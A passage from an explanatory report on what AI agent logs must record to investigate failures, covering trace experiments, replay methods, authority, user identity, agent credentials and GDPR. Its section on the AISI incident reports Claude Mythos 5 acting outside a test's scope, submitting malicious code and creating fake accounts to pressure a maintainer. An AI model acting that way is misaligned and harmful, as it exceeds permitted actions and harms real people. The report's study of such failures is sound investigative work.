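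| Tool and state information | Inputs, general outputs, tool arguments and results, changes to stored data | 81% to 100% |

The zero for decision content results partly from the experiment's design. Zhu and Pu built the faulty runs in pairs that had the same symptom but began at different steps. Once they removed the decision content, the two logs in each pair were identical, character for character, so no person or program could have averaged better than 50%. The finding is therefore certain for faults of this kind, but the experiment does not measure how many real failures have this form.

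A small test with a different kind of fault gave a similar result. In 25 runs, a component accepted evidence that it should first have reconciled with other information. GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of the faulty steps from full traces and none from traces without the decision content.

The models also found more faulty steps when the log named the component (the part of the system, not the user) behind each event. With a compact log of component identities, decisions, provenance and the values compared in the final check, they found 86% to 100% of faulty steps. When Zhu and Pu removed the component identities from that log, the range fell to 6% to 62%.

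Four of the five models did as well or better without tool and state information. The tools in these runs worked correctly, though, so this result isn't a good reason to stop logging that information. If the letter system had posted the same letter twice, its logged state would be the main evidence.

Zhu and Pu also gave the same five models 218 of the TraceElephant runs to see whether the pattern held for natural failures. The models found 10% to 24% of the decisive steps with the content included and none with it redacted. Content therefore matters for natural failures too, but the high scores apparently depended on the faults being planted. Two models that found 97% of the planted faults found at most 24% of the natural ones, although Zhu and Pu had shortened each request to 3,000 characters, which may have removed useful evidence.

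#### Whether a model admits that the log is insufficient

The paired runs also tested whether the models would report missing evidence. If two logs are identical but the faults began at different steps, the only correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient, and the models were instructed to give that answer.

When the log contained very little, no model named a cause. The table shows the results for a log that was detailed but lacked the information needed to tell the two explanations apart.

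| Model | Faulty steps found with a full trace | Named a cause without enough evidence | The same, when told to rule out alternatives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |

A detailed log with one crucial gap can thus be more dangerous than a thin one, at least when an AI model reads it. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were good at finding faults, but they usually or always named a cause even when there wasn't enough evidence for one. Telling the models to rule out alternatives helped three of them, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer 34% of the cases with enough evidence, up from 24%.

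An office that plans to use a model to investigate its logs could run a similar test. It could take a complete trace of a known failure, delete the passage from the manual that caused the failure, and check whether the model still names a cause.

### Mahale's four steps

A log shows one run as it happened. To measure whether a step made a difference, an investigator has to redo that step and compare the outcomes. Mahale uses a small invented process to show how this can go wrong. It has four steps, and each produces a 0 or a 1:

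1. A random choice that nothing later uses.
2. A retrieval, also random.
3. Another random choice that nothing later uses.
4. A tool call, which copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome depends equally on the retrieval and the tool call:

`outcome = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call`

In the run under investigation, both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

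An investigator can't tell the decisive retrieval from the irrelevant first step by redoing each one, letting everything after it run again with fresh randomness, and averaging the results over many attempts. Redoing the retrieval gives an average outcome of 0.5, so its estimated effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Redoing step 1 gives the same average and the same estimate, because the retrieval runs again too. Mahale proves that the two estimates are equal for every possible run of this process, so more repetitions wouldn't separate them.

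The remedy is to reuse the original random draws in the later steps, so that they change only if the redone step affects them.

| Step | Estimated effect with fresh randomness | Estimated effect with the original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unused choice | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. Unused choice | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Both irrelevant steps now have an effect of zero, but a zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. Changing the retrieval then raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other half by the same amount, so the total effect is zero even though the retrieval influences the outcome in two ways.

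A step can also appear to have no effect because it gives the same result every time. For example, if the benefits office repeated the manual search against the January index, it would keep getting the old section 12. To see the step's effect, the office has to replace that passage with the current one, as in the test in the section on source attribution.

Different methods can also identify different causes for the same run. Mahale compared the second method with a rule proposed by Shah (2026), which selects the latest step that still has a measurable effect. In 60 runs of the four-step process, Shah's rule always selected the tool call, but the retrieval had the largest effect with the original randomness in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the first shows where the outcome became fixed and the second shows which step's choice made the difference. In the benefits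 office, the first might be the request to post the letter and the second the outdated manual passage. An incident report should state which of these "the cause" refers to.

#### What the log would have to contain

Mahale derives a list of requirements from this analysis. Some are familiar, such as the order of steps, their full content and the exact serving software. Others go well beyond the usual proposals:

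- the key that generated each random draw, which must depend only on the run, the step and the number of the attempt;
- the probabilities of the outputs that the model could have chosen at each draw;
- a label showing which tools an investigator can safely run again, which would exclude posting letters;
- the outside data that each tool read, as it was at the time;
- a fixed rule for judging the outcome that doesn't itself rely on a model.

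According to Mahale, recording the random keys adds no overhead if engineers design it in from the start, but the keys cannot be added afterwards. The probabilities add the most overhead, and the estimates are still possible without them, though less precise. Mahale would also keep the records of runs for as long as the system's technical documentation. The AI Act requires the documentation to be kept for ten years and the logs for at least six months.

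An office that uses a hosted model can't meet the first two requirements by itself, because the provider controls the random draws. It can still use the test from the section on source attribution, which repeats only the model call that requested the letter. No intermediate steps run again, so the effect of a later step can't be mistaken for the effect of an irrelevant earlier one. The test would miss indirect effects, for example if the old passage had also led the agent to skip a second search.

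Mahale's example proves that a reasonable method can mislead, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real agents. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether the signals that monitoring tools use to rank steps identify the steps that mattered, but had no live system to run it on.

### The AISI incident: replaying the scenario

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used replays to investigate an incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July, during a routine cybersecurity test. The transfers revealed a problem, but the team had to investigate further to learn what the agents had done.

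Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions that were outside the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

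The model often concluded in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated, which offered a ready explanation for its attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this explanation in simulated copies of the original test. The model frequently reasoned the same way there and gave invalid justifications for its conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

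Someone with only the original log might well have recorded "the model believed it was in a simulation" as the cause. The replays weaken that explanation but don't establish the cause. They were themselves simulations, so the model may have behaved differently in them than in the original test. A replay like this requires access to the same model and a record detailed enough to rebuild the scenario.

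### From the faulty step to the responsible party

Even if the benefits office has proved that the old manual passage produced the wrong date, it may not know whether the agent had permission to send letters without review, or whether anyone could have stopped this letter.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an investigator can answer such yes-or-no questions from a log only if it classifies events in the categories that the law uses and records the relation on which the answer depends. In Janssen's example, one agent reads confidential files about a business deal, and another sends messages to a trading desk. The log shows that both acted within their permissions. Any breach would consist of information passing from the files to the messages, and a plain list of actions doesn't show whether that happened.

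For the claimant's letter, an investigator needs to know whether the agent had valid authority to post it. A successful tool call shows that the software allowed the agent to post the letter. To establish authority, the log would also have to include the original grant of permission, its scope and any withdrawal, all linked to the time of posting. It would also have to record who had the power to stop the letter, and how long they had to do it, to show that a person could have intervened.

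Janssen claims only that this information is necessary. A log could include all of it and still be false or incomplete. Janssen has also designed an experiment but has not reported any results. In the experiment, three expert panels would try to answer the same questions from a plain log, a log with provenance, or a log with provenance and legal categories.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion by analysis, arguing that a record designed for a single decision doesn't fit agents because they spread decisions, evidence and responsibility across many components. Solozobov's own format includes a record of human overrides, but it can't distinguish a careful review from a formality. If a caseworker had approved the letter in two seconds, no one could question the approval on that basis unless the log recorded how long the review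 took.

### Proposals for more fields

Several researchers have proposed logs or incident reports with far more than six fields. Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information and match each to the causes it could help identify. These causes include the system factors introduced earlier and "contextual factors", such as the task, the tools and the information available. They also include "cognitive errors", which are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

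| Information | Causes it could help identify |
|---|---|
| System prompt; logs of the harness's components | System factors |
| User prompt; external information such as web pages | Contextual factors |
| Reasoning traces; responses and actions; log metadata | All three |
| Details of tools, including their version, state and errors | Contextual factors |
| Model configuration and access to the model | All three, mainly by allowing reconstruction |

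The list helps an organisation plan what to log, because it can see which explanations it couldn't test if it left something out. But some of the matches are doubtful. Ezell and colleagues don't link external information to cognitive errors, yet an investigator has to see a manual passage to tell whether a model misread it. The TraceElephant results also suggest that inputs deserve more weight than the list gives them.

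*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, focuses on people working with AI. Its proposed schema records the approvals and transfers of authority mentioned earlier, as well as the system's declared role and the role it actually played. Recording both roles could help in the benefits office if the office's policy described the agent as a drafting aid but caseworkers let it post letters they hadn't read. The paper applies the schema to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. These examples show what the fields would contain, but they don't test whether the fields help investigators reach better conclusions.

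Several of the elements that Pustozerova and colleagues propose for security incident reports compare what an agent could do with what it did:

- the autonomy its designers allowed, and the autonomy it exercised;
- the tools available to it, and the tools it used;
- the planned arrangement of agents, and the agents that took part.

Pustozerova and colleagues also ask for the chain of delegation from the person or agent that began the task, and the identity behind each tool call. These fields would help investigators trace an attack that entered through another agent. Their list includes the authentication tokens used for tools, which need care because a log that stored working tokens would attract attackers. Recording an identifier for each token would usually be enough. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory.

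A standard for incident reports is also being prepared. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. The largest category describes the incident and the harm it caused, so an organisation could complete such a report and still lack the log it needs to explain what went wrong.

### Which additions have experimental support

| Addition to the log | Best evidence that it helps |
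|---|---|
| Complete input to every model call | Removing it from 220 natural failures cut step accuracy from 0.30 to 0.19 |
| Agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design | Removing them from the same failures cut step accuracy to 0.23 |
| What each step decided, and which component acted | Large effects in planted faults |
| What each reference pointed to | Effects in planted faults that varied widely between models |
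| An environment for re-running steps | A gain of three percentage points on natural failures |
| Keys for random draws, and output probabilities | A mathematical example |
| Memory reads and writes | Hagar's finding that saved notes change answers, but no test of the log field |
| Tool state | No test on failures caused by tools |
| Autonomy, delegation, authority and human oversight | Legal analysis, examples and expert opinion |

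An organisation that can add only one field should probably log the model's complete inputs, because they have the strongest support in evidence from naturally occurring failures. They also contain much of what the other fields would hold, including retrieved passages, tool results and any saved notes that reached the model.

Fields that record authority and oversight may still be useful, although no experiments have tested them. Both benchmarks test whether the step that went wrong can be identified, so they can't measure the value of recording who had permission to act or what role the user had. They also don't isolate the value of timestamps, because Zhu and Pu left the order of events visible in every version of their logs.

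## User roles: what a role can prove and what only an identity can

The thin record gives the user role as "Caseworker". If the benefits office employs 200 caseworkers, that entry fits all of them. It may be enough to show that the user had permission to request the letter, but not which caseworker requested it. An office that omits identities to protect privacy should know which questions it won't be able to answer.

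### Message label, job function, legal position

People who work with agents use "role" in three ways:

| Use of "role" | Typical values | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a message in a conversation with a model | System, user, assistant, tool | "User", for the caseworker's request |
| A person's function and permissions | Caseworker, team leader, administrator | Caseworker |
| An organisation's position under a law | Provider, deployer | Deployer |

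The user-role field in a minimum log should hold the person's function and permissions. Software can easily fill it instead with the message label "user", which applies to every request. An organisation's legal position belongs in a separate field or in the system's documentation, because it doesn't change from one caseworker to the next.

### Role claimed, role assigned, permissions in force

Even a field with the right meaning could contain any of these:

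- the role claimed, which is whatever the person or their software states;
- the role assigned, which is what the office's staff directory lists;
- the permissions in force, which are what the office's systems would have let the person do at that moment.

Suppose the caseworker was covering for a team leader during the week of 16 March. She might have picked "team leader" from a menu while the directory still listed her as a caseworker, and a temporary rule might have let her post letters without review until Friday. Only the temporary rule shows that the office allowed her to post the letter.

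A role that a user claims in a prompt deserves the least trust, because anyone can type "I'm an administrator, so skip the check" and the model can't reliably verify it. The software should take the role from the sign-in system. It should also log the claim, because a false claim is evidence of an attempt to get round the rules.

An assigned role is more reliable, but its name may not match the permissions behind it. NIST's August 2026 post on agents and identity, *Back to the Future*, describes overly broad role-based access as a persistent problem. One cause is "entitlements creep", in which people collect access rights over the years and nobody removes the old ones. Two people with the role "caseworker" may then have quite different permissions.

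A useful record contains the name of the role, the system that supplied it and the permission the software checked before acting. The record can refer to a dated copy of the office's access rules instead of listing every permission, as long as the office keeps that copy.

### The argument for recording only the role

The case for leaving identities out of the log goes like this:

1. Accountability turns on the authority behind a request. What matters about the letter is whether the office had authorised someone to send it.
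2. A role shows that authority.
3. Recording a person's identity adds a privacy risk.
4. The log should therefore record the role alone.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) supports part of this, noting that a service can establish that an agent has authority to do something without learning who granted it. Flanagan also describes what someone could learn by linking a person's agents. A person might ask an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Nobody involved in selling the ticket needs to know all of that.

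But Flanagan suggests that the most compelling reason to identify an agent may be to settle who is liable when something goes wrong, and doesn't argue for role-only logs. The privacy worry is mainly that outside services could combine what they learn about a customer. It applies less to a benefits office's internal log of its staff's actions, although staff have privacy interests too.

When the letter system receives a request, it only has to check whether the request is authorised, and a role or permission may well be enough for that. But an investigator six weeks later has to find out whether the authority was genuine and whether the person used it properly.

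### Four cases that test the argument

#### A stolen account

A role shows what an account could do, which matches the user's authority only if the right person is using the account. For example, an attacker might sign in with a caseworker's stolen password and have the agent write to 30 claimants asking for their bank details. The log would correctly give the role as "caseworker", and the account would have permission to send letters, but the attacker would have no authority.

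If someone misused a caseworker's account without the caseworker's knowledge, a log that recorded only roles would tell the office that one of 200 accounts was involved, and the office might have to lock them all. An account identifier would show which account was misused, but it would also cast suspicion on the innocent caseworker. Before accusing anyone, the office would need sign-in records showing the time, device and location.

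An attacker doesn't always need a password to use someone else's account. After a sign-in, software often relies on a token, a piece of data that works like a pass. NIST warns that common types of token and key don't prove identity, because anyone who gets hold of one can use it. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers. Better protection makes theft less likely, but an identifier in a log still names an account, not necessarily the person using it.

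#### One person misusing a shared role

A caseworker asks the agent to summarise her neighbours' files. Her role lets her open any file, so each request looks proper on its own. The problem is her reason for asking, which no one can tell from her role.

An identifier at least makes one person's unusual activity visible. If 200 caseworkers each request 10 summaries a day, the log gains 2,000 records a day. If one of them requests 50 more, the total rises by 2.5%, which looks like a busy day. Grouping the records by person shows that one caseworker requested 60 summaries and the others requested about 10 each.

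This works only if people have separate accounts. If the whole team signs in as "caseworker", the account identifier is no more informative than the role. NIST's post describes shared credentials as a bad idea in every context, because they break the link between an action and whoever took it.

#### A changed job

A role recorded at the time of an action shows what job the user held then, which a staff number alone does not. Suppose the caseworker moved to the training department on 1 April. If the log held only her staff number, an investigator who looked it up in late April would find a trainer, and might conclude that she should not have been writing to claimants. The role stored on 16 March would show that she was a caseworker at the time.

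The stored role can also be out of date. If she had changed jobs on 9 March and nobody updated the directory until 20 March, the log would still show "caseworker" for the 16th. To find the error, the office would have to compare the log with her personnel file, which requires knowing who she is. An investigator therefore needs both the identity and the role at the time.

#### A claimant with no role

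The claimant never made a request to the agent, so the user-role field describes someone else. Nobody can use a role-only log to find the runs that affected this claimant unless it also has a case number or a reference number from the letter.

If the office let the public use the agent directly, the role field might contain "claimant" for many thousands of people. Someone who impersonated a claimant to redirect their payments would have the same entry as the real claimant. But the privacy argument against logging identities is also strongest here, because claimants can't easily use another service, and an identity in the log would connect them to whatever they told the agent about their health or income.

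#### What is left of the argument

The privacy premise holds in all four cases. The other two premises don't hold as stated, because someone can abuse genuine authority and a role can be accurate even when the person using it has no authority, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The privacy risk is a stronger reason to limit who can see an identity and where it is sent, perhaps by storing a pseudonymous identifier instead of a name, than to record nothing about which person acted.

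Role-only records are still sensible for some purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether administrators get slower answers than caseworkers doesn't need to know who they are. An outside supplier that only has to check that a request is authorised doesn't need to know who sent it.

### Rules that require an identity

Some laws require logs to identify people, not just record their roles. The clearest case in the AI Act is Article 12(3)(d), described earlier, which requires logs of remote biometric identification to identify the people who verify a match. In the European Commission's text, this rule refers to Article 14(5) for what the verification involves.

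Article 14(5) requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, border control and similar uses. Two log entries that both read "verifying officer" could come from one officer who clicked twice, so the log needs an identifier that distinguishes individuals to show that two people checked.

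Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, as adopted in 2016, requires the systems of police forces and other authorities that deal with crime to log each time someone consults or discloses personal data. The log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, "as far as possible", who did it. A recital adds that the person's identity should help to establish the justification. A police officer's role explains why she has access to a database, but not why she looked up a particular person.

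The US Security Rule for health data, issued in 2003 under the health privacy law HIPAA, requires a unique name or number for identifying and tracking each user. A staff number meets this requirement, but a role shared by several people doesn't. The health department proposed extensive changes to the rule in January 2025, so a hospital should check the current wording before designing a log.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 1997 rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, go further for signatures. They cover drug manufacturers, among others, and require time-stamped audit trails of the entries and changes that operators make. Each electronic signature must belong to one person. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, not just a staff number, along with the date and time and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

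These laws deal with different acts, but each makes an organisation answer for what one individual did. They probably don't cover the benefits office's letter. An office in the US federal government would still have to meet NIST's control AU-3, which requires audit records to include the identity of people associated with an event. Other offices may have only practical reasons to record who made a request, so that person's identity is easier to leave out.

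### 32 hours of logging and no individuals

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how a small company came to leave it out. The company makes AI software that supports training and work in industrial settings, and has about ten people in development and related jobs. In November 2025, eight of them spent 90 minutes working through 14 requirements that the researchers had drawn from the AI Act. One requirement was logging, which the developers already wanted because it would help them find faults.

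Two developers then installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs and outputs of model calls. The installation took about 32 person-hours over two working days. They hit a configuration problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed them only one more day because a customer was waiting for a delivery. One engineer said the team had previously relied on customers' incomplete descriptions of errors, but "now we can trace exactly what happened".

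However, the log recorded use by organisation, not by individual. It could show which customer's staff had received a bad answer, but not which employee had asked the question or checked the answer. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos identify this as a gap against Article 12(3)(d). They note that closing the gap would mean changing how the software handles sign-ins and logging, and might conflict with data privacy.

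The company wasn't breaking the law, because none of its products is high-risk. Article 12(3)(d) wouldn't apply to most high-risk systems either. The 32 hours are also a poor guide to how much time a full log takes. They were spent on a log that doesn't identify individuals, and the study has no estimate for adding them. The study covers one company, and Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer.

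The study suggests why the gap might last. The developers cared about requirements that helped users or helped them do their own work, and regarded those that mainly served auditors as paperwork. Engineers can usually fix a bug without knowing who triggered it, so a team that builds its log for debugging has little reason to record individual identities. It may not realize it needs them until someone disputes a decision.

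### When an agent uses a person's credentials

Recording the person isn't enough if an agent can act in that person's name. Suppose the benefits agent signs in to the letter system with the caseworker's password. The letter system will log that she posted the letter, just as if she had written it herself.

NIST describes this as a common way to deploy agents. People give an agent their passwords, or run it on their own computer under their own account, because it's quick. Doing so undermines non-repudiation, which means having enough evidence that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it. The caseworker could truthfully say that the agent chose the date, but she couldn't prove it from the letter system's log. She could also falsely blame the agent for a letter she had typed.

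What an investigator can learn from the letter system depends on how the agent signs in:

| The agent signs in with | Entry in the letter system | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker's account | "Caseworker 4417 posted a letter" | Whether she or the agent did it |
| One account shared by all the office's agents | "AI service posted a letter" | Which agent did it, and for whom |
| Its own account | "Benefits agent posted a letter" | For whom |
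| Its own account, with the caseworker's identity attached | "Benefits agent posted a letter for caseworker 4417" | Whether she asked for this letter |

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends the arrangement in the last row for agents that act on behalf of users. One way to set it up works as follows:

1. The caseworker signs in, and the office's identity system issues a token for her.
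2. The agent signs in with its own credentials and passes her token along as extra information.
3. Software checks that her token is valid.
4. The identity system issues a new token with two entries, one that identifies the agent and one, called "onBehalfOf", that identifies the caseworker.
5. The agent presents the new token to the letter system, which can log both.

The agent never signs in as the caseworker, so the two remain distinct in the letter system. AWS describes this version as a custom addition to Cognito, its sign-in service. AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, has a similar function built in.

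An "on behalf of" entry can still overstate what the user authorised. NIST warns that agents may do things that the user hasn't fully understood or agreed to. In the benefits office's run, the caseworker asked for a letter, but the letter system's entry would look the same if she had asked only for the deadline and the agent had written to the claimant anyway. So the log must also link the letter to her request and to a record of what she had authorised the agent to do.

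Asking a caseworker to approve each action would tie the action more firmly to her, but only if she reads what she approves. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated sign-in prompts until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. With individual identifiers, an investigator could see that one caseworker had approved 300 letters in an hour. If the log recorded only the role "caseworker", those 300 approvals could also have come from 100 people who each checked three letters.

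#### Chains of agents

In the example with two sub-agents from the section on timestamps, a main agent sits between the caseworker and the letter sub-agent. If the log records only the caseworker and the letter sub-agent, it will show that the sub-agent acted for the caseworker, but not which agent gave it the task or what permissions came with the task.

Each hand-over therefore needs its own record of who delegated, to whom, for which person and with what permissions. The permissions should usually narrow at each step, since the research sub-agent has to read the manual but does not need to post letters. NIST's post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification under development that would carry authorisation details along the chain so that systems can enforce such limits.

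How to make the chain visible depends on the software. In AWS, a "role" is an identity with a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. If one agent directly takes on another's role, AWS recommends putting the first agent's identifier in the session name. If the agents instead exchange messages through AgentCore, each runs under a separate session and the roles don't form a chain, so the messages have to carry a linking identifier for anyone to reconstruct who called whom.

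A log should also identify both the agent's program and the running copy that acted, and make clear which identifier is which. Flanagan reports that engineers at the 127th meeting of the IETF discussed this distinction. "Letter agent", for example, might mean the program that has written thousands of letters or the copy that ran at 10:42 on 16 March. The program's identifier helps to find other claimants with the same problem, and the copy's identifier helps to find the run in dispute.

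#### NIST's project on agent identity

No common standard settles these questions yet. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out plans for a NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link agents to specific users, and attribute each agent's actions to that agent. They also ask the public how to trace an agent's action back to a person's authorisation, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task.

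The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 10 November. The abstract still describes the demonstration project as planned. Agents that move between public bodies face a further obstacle, at least in the United States. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said the government has no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

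The NIST project will begin with agents that organisations run themselves, and it leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. That excludes a situation the benefits office may face now or soon. A claimant could give a personal agent the password to their benefits account and ask it to file an appeal. The office doesn't control that agent, and NIST acknowledges that organisations may struggle to tell such an agent from its user. If the agent missed the deadline or appealed against the wrong decision, the office's log would record the mistake as the claimant's.

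## How far a log can avoid identifying people

An office that wants names out of its log can delete them, replace them with codes or never collect them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a log without names is often still personal data, because the remaining fields can identify a person.

### Identified, pseudonymous and anonymous data

Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person.

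| Kind of data | Meaning | Example from the benefits office | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | The record itself picks out the person | "J. Marsh, caseworker 4417" | Yes |
| Pseudonymous | A code stands for the person, and only separately held information links the two | "User c7e2, caseworker" | Yes, at least for anyone who can get that information |
| Anonymous | The data doesn't relate to anyone identified or identifiable | "The agent posted 3,120 letters in March" | No |

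The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose. The office therefore has to decide the log's purpose before choosing its fields. For example, a log for investigating misuse would arguably be inadequate if investigators could never use it to identify the person responsible.

A log that the office keeps to monitor software can also be data about its staff. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of EU data protection authorities, explains that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. In one example, a firm collects taxi locations to plan better routes, but the data also shows when drivers take breaks. The benefits agent's timestamps would also show when caseworkers take breaks. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in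 which record-keeping for accountability raised fears of surveillance and met resistance.

According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. Data is anonymous if the likelihood of identifying someone from it is insignificant, though it need not be zero. Under the draft, organisations should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable.

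### *EDPS v SRB*: the same codes in different hands

Coded data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB had replaced names with random codes that only it could link back to the names.

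Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB went to court. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, gives the main findings:

- A personal opinion relates to its author, because it expresses that person's thinking.
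- Pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone. The codes may prevent anyone but the original holder from identifying the people.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collecting organisation can identify when it collects the data. The SRB therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could work out.

Replacing names with codes doesn't take the benefits office's log outside the GDPR, because the office can find out whose codes they are. The log would also be personal data for a company that hosts it on the office's instructions, even if the company never saw the key to the codes, because the EDPB would judge the data from the office's perspective. If a university team received a copy for its own research, the copy might be anonymous for that team, depending on the team's own means of identifying people.

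That exception is narrow. If the team is reasonably likely to pass the copy to someone who may be able to identify the caseworkers, the EDPB would treat the data as personal for both the team and the recipient. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical protection but can't replace it.

The EDPB had also adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, before the ruling. Under that draft, as summarised in Lexgo's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on pseudonymisation*, an organisation should make the codes hard to reverse, deal with other details that could identify someone, and control who receives the data. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, the board's February 2026 work programme still listed both sets of guidelines as future work.

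#### The definition of personal data in 2026

The legal definition of personal data has not changed, although the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025. The proposal, called the Digital Omnibus, is separate from the AI omnibus that delayed the logging duties. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, it would have made identifiability depend on which organisation holds the data. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed this in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026, which Lexgo describes as treating the definition as a red line.

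The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition and added an amendment on pseudonymisation. According to a Council working paper, such an amendment could move parts of the GDPR's explanatory text on identifiability into the law itself and have the EDPB give an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. An office designing a log now should work from the current definition and the 2025 ruling.

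### From 40 caseworkers to one

Suppose the office stores only the role, the site and the time, with no name or code. The role is "appeals caseworker", which 40 of the office's 200 caseworkers hold, and three of those 40 work at the Northgate site. At 10:42 on 16 March, one of the three was on leave and another was on a training course.

| What a reader of the log knows | Caseworkers who fit |
|---|---|
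| An appeals caseworker made the request | 40 |
| The request came from Northgate | 3 |
| It came at 10:42 on 16 March, and the reader has the staff rota | 1 |

No single field identifies the person, but a combination of details can. In the EDPB's example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog. To identify the person in the log, the reader also needs the rota, and any colleague at Northgate either has it or remembers who was in that morning. The EDPB names colleagues and rogue employees among the people whose knowledge may matter.

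K-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998, measures how well a log avoids identifying people. Attributes that identify someone only in combination, such as role, site and time, are called quasi-identifiers. A dataset is k-anonymous if at least *k* people share each combination of quasi-identifiers. If the log records only the role, *k* is 40. Adding the site lowers *k* to 3 for the whole dataset, even if every other site has ten appeals caseworkers, because *k* is the size of the smallest group. With the exact minute and the rota, *k* falls to 1.

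Data fails "No Record Isolation", one of the EDPB's tests for anonymity, if it contains a unique combination of attributes relating to one person. A precise timestamp makes nearly every log record unique, so a detailed agent log will almost always fail. The office then has to check whether anyone could use the unique record to single out a person, because failing the test doesn't prove that the data is personal.

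The office could store "16 March, morning" instead of 10:42, which might bring *k* back to 2 or 3. But several records together can still identify someone. If a session identifier links a request on Monday, when Marsh and Okafor were working, to one on Thursday, when Okafor and Lind were working, then Okafor made both. A log can also reveal something about each person in a group without showing who made which request. If it shows that all three Northgate caseworkers post letters without opening them, the reader knows this about each of them.

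Blurring the time also destroys evidence of the order of events, so it makes more sense to keep exact times in a restricted log and blur them in copies for wider use. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly distinguish the evidence an organisation logs from what it discloses in an incident report. They suggest that standard reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough that each covers many reports. If the categories are too broad, however, readers can't distinguish one kind of incident from another.

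### Names, circumstances and style in prompts

A log that replaces the user's name with a role may still contain the name in the prompt. Suppose a caseworker types:

"Dana's off for her scan so ive got her cases. The lad from the bakery fire wants to know about his appeal again, can u look pls"

This message contains information about three people. It names a colleague, Dana, and mentions her health. It describes a claimant whom any reader of the local paper could probably identify. It also contains clues to the writer's identity, because the writer covers Dana's cases and types "ive", "u" and "pls". Software that removes names would remove only "Dana".

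The text users type can reveal who they are even when their names are removed. In August 2006, the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names. Within days, *New York Times* reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from searches that mentioned her town and people who shared her surname.

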